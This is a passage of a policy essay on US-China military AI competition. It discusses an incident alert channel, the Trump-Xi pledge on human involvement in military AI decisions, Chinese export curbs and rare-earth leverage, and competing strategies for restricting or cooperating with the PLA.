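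EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. Qi proposes giving such a channel the narrow job of establishing whether an anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading. The two sides would quickly tell each other when the anomaly happened, what it affected, how sure they were of the cause and what they had done to contain it. This narrow focus is sensible because two governments in a crisis might agree that a radar has failed, even though they are unlikely to agree on who is to blame.

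A US-China channel for AI incidents would need to include military officers. Fudan University researchers observed in May that trade negotiators were doing most of the coordination for the AI talks, and expected the talks to lean towards trade. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes military and civilian subgroups, shared definitions and a review after each incident. Its format is based on the two militaries' existing talks on safety at sea. China suspended those talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, so a similar channel might close just when both sides needed it.

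Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even under Bessent's wording, an officer who approved 1,000 computer-generated targets in a minute would count as involved.

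### What China can withhold

China can raise barriers too. On 16 October it proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. It could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and Washington justifies its own restrictions in similar terms.

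The PLA would lose nothing under these rules. If the rules covered open-weight releases, American companies that rely on Chinese models could lose access to new ones, and foreign researchers would find it harder to study what the PLA might be using.

Minerals give China more immediate leverage. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into the strong magnets in drone motors and guided missiles. In September 2025, Washington extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, Beijing announced new rare-earth controls under which it would generally refuse licences for foreign military use. The two governments then suspended both measures in a trade truce. Beijing had other grievances at the time, but the episode suggests that it can make Washington suspend a restriction, and that a campaign against Chinese military AI could leave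 American drone makers short of parts.

### Slow the PLA wherever possible

A war over Taiwan would kill far more people than any likely software accident in peacetime, and China is less likely to start one if its leaders doubt they would win. On this view, anything that makes a Chinese kill chain slower or less reliable is worth having. Helping China make its military AI safer seems naive, because a well-tested targeting system is also a better weapon. Bessent's claim that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models reflects similar reasoning.

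This argument relies on Chinese leaders noticing that their systems are unreliable, and false reporting makes that less certain. It also relies on accidents and wars being separate, but an accident during a crisis could start the war that the policy was meant to prevent.

### Slow the weapons, share the safeguards

CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) recommends constraining Chinese military AI narrowly, avoiding self-defeating steps, and negotiating with Beijing to reduce risks. It describes five ways military AI could raise the risk of war. Restrictions could help prevent one of them, China gaining a military edge. The other four involve decision-making and information, drones, surveillance, and command networks, where American systems could make war more likely as well as Chinese ones.

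Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* argues that the two countries can't realistically give up military AI, but could develop common expectations of rigorous testing before they field it. The difficulty is deciding what to share. A procedure for confirming a false alarm, or a rule for what a drone does when it loses contact, makes accidents less likely without helping a missile hit a ship. Detailed results on how decoys fool a detector would help a missile find its target. Fewer topics are therefore safe to share than a general call for common testing expectations suggests, but the safe ones are useful and take little effort to discuss.

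Restrictions and talks can evidently coexist for a while. The American rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think new chip curbs will test the relationship.

### Stop trying

One argument for lifting foreign restrictions is that they may achieve little. If the PLA's main problems are its own data, habits and politics, the restrictions delay it only modestly while giving Beijing a reason to retaliate and to assume the worst about American intentions. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) broadly agree that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Chinese officials say they oppose an AI arms race and want the United Nations to lead on rules for military AI. Without the restrictions, Washington and Beijing might discuss shared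 dangers more easily.

But the PLA wanted AI before the chip controls, and would still want it for Taiwan if the controls ended. Qi, who favours cooperation, accepts that both sides want to use military AI to change the balance in their favour and that neither is likely to make concessions on it. Washington's decision to allow H200 sales didn't stop Beijing from building its own chips or proposing its own export curbs. That decision is weak evidence about what a real change of policy would do, because it was a single, partial relaxation and many other restrictions remained.

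### Evidence that would settle it

PLA contracts could show whether restrictions lead to rushed deployment. If units that depended on foreign chips shortened their trials after new controls, while similar units that didn't need those chips did not, the case for slowing everything would look much weaker. If both groups kept testing as before, the fear of rushed deployment would look exaggerated.

Changes in Chinese military AI spending could test the claim that denying China technology intensifies its rivalry with the United States. A rise soon after new controls would support the claim, especially if internal documents cited the controls as the reason. A similar rise after Washington relaxed the controls would suggest that Taiwan and the PLA's own plans mattered more than the controls did.

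The alert channel is the most direct test of whether the two countries can cooperate on safety while they compete. A useful sign would be if someone with military authority in China promptly answered an American question about a drone or a radar during a dispute over Taiwan.
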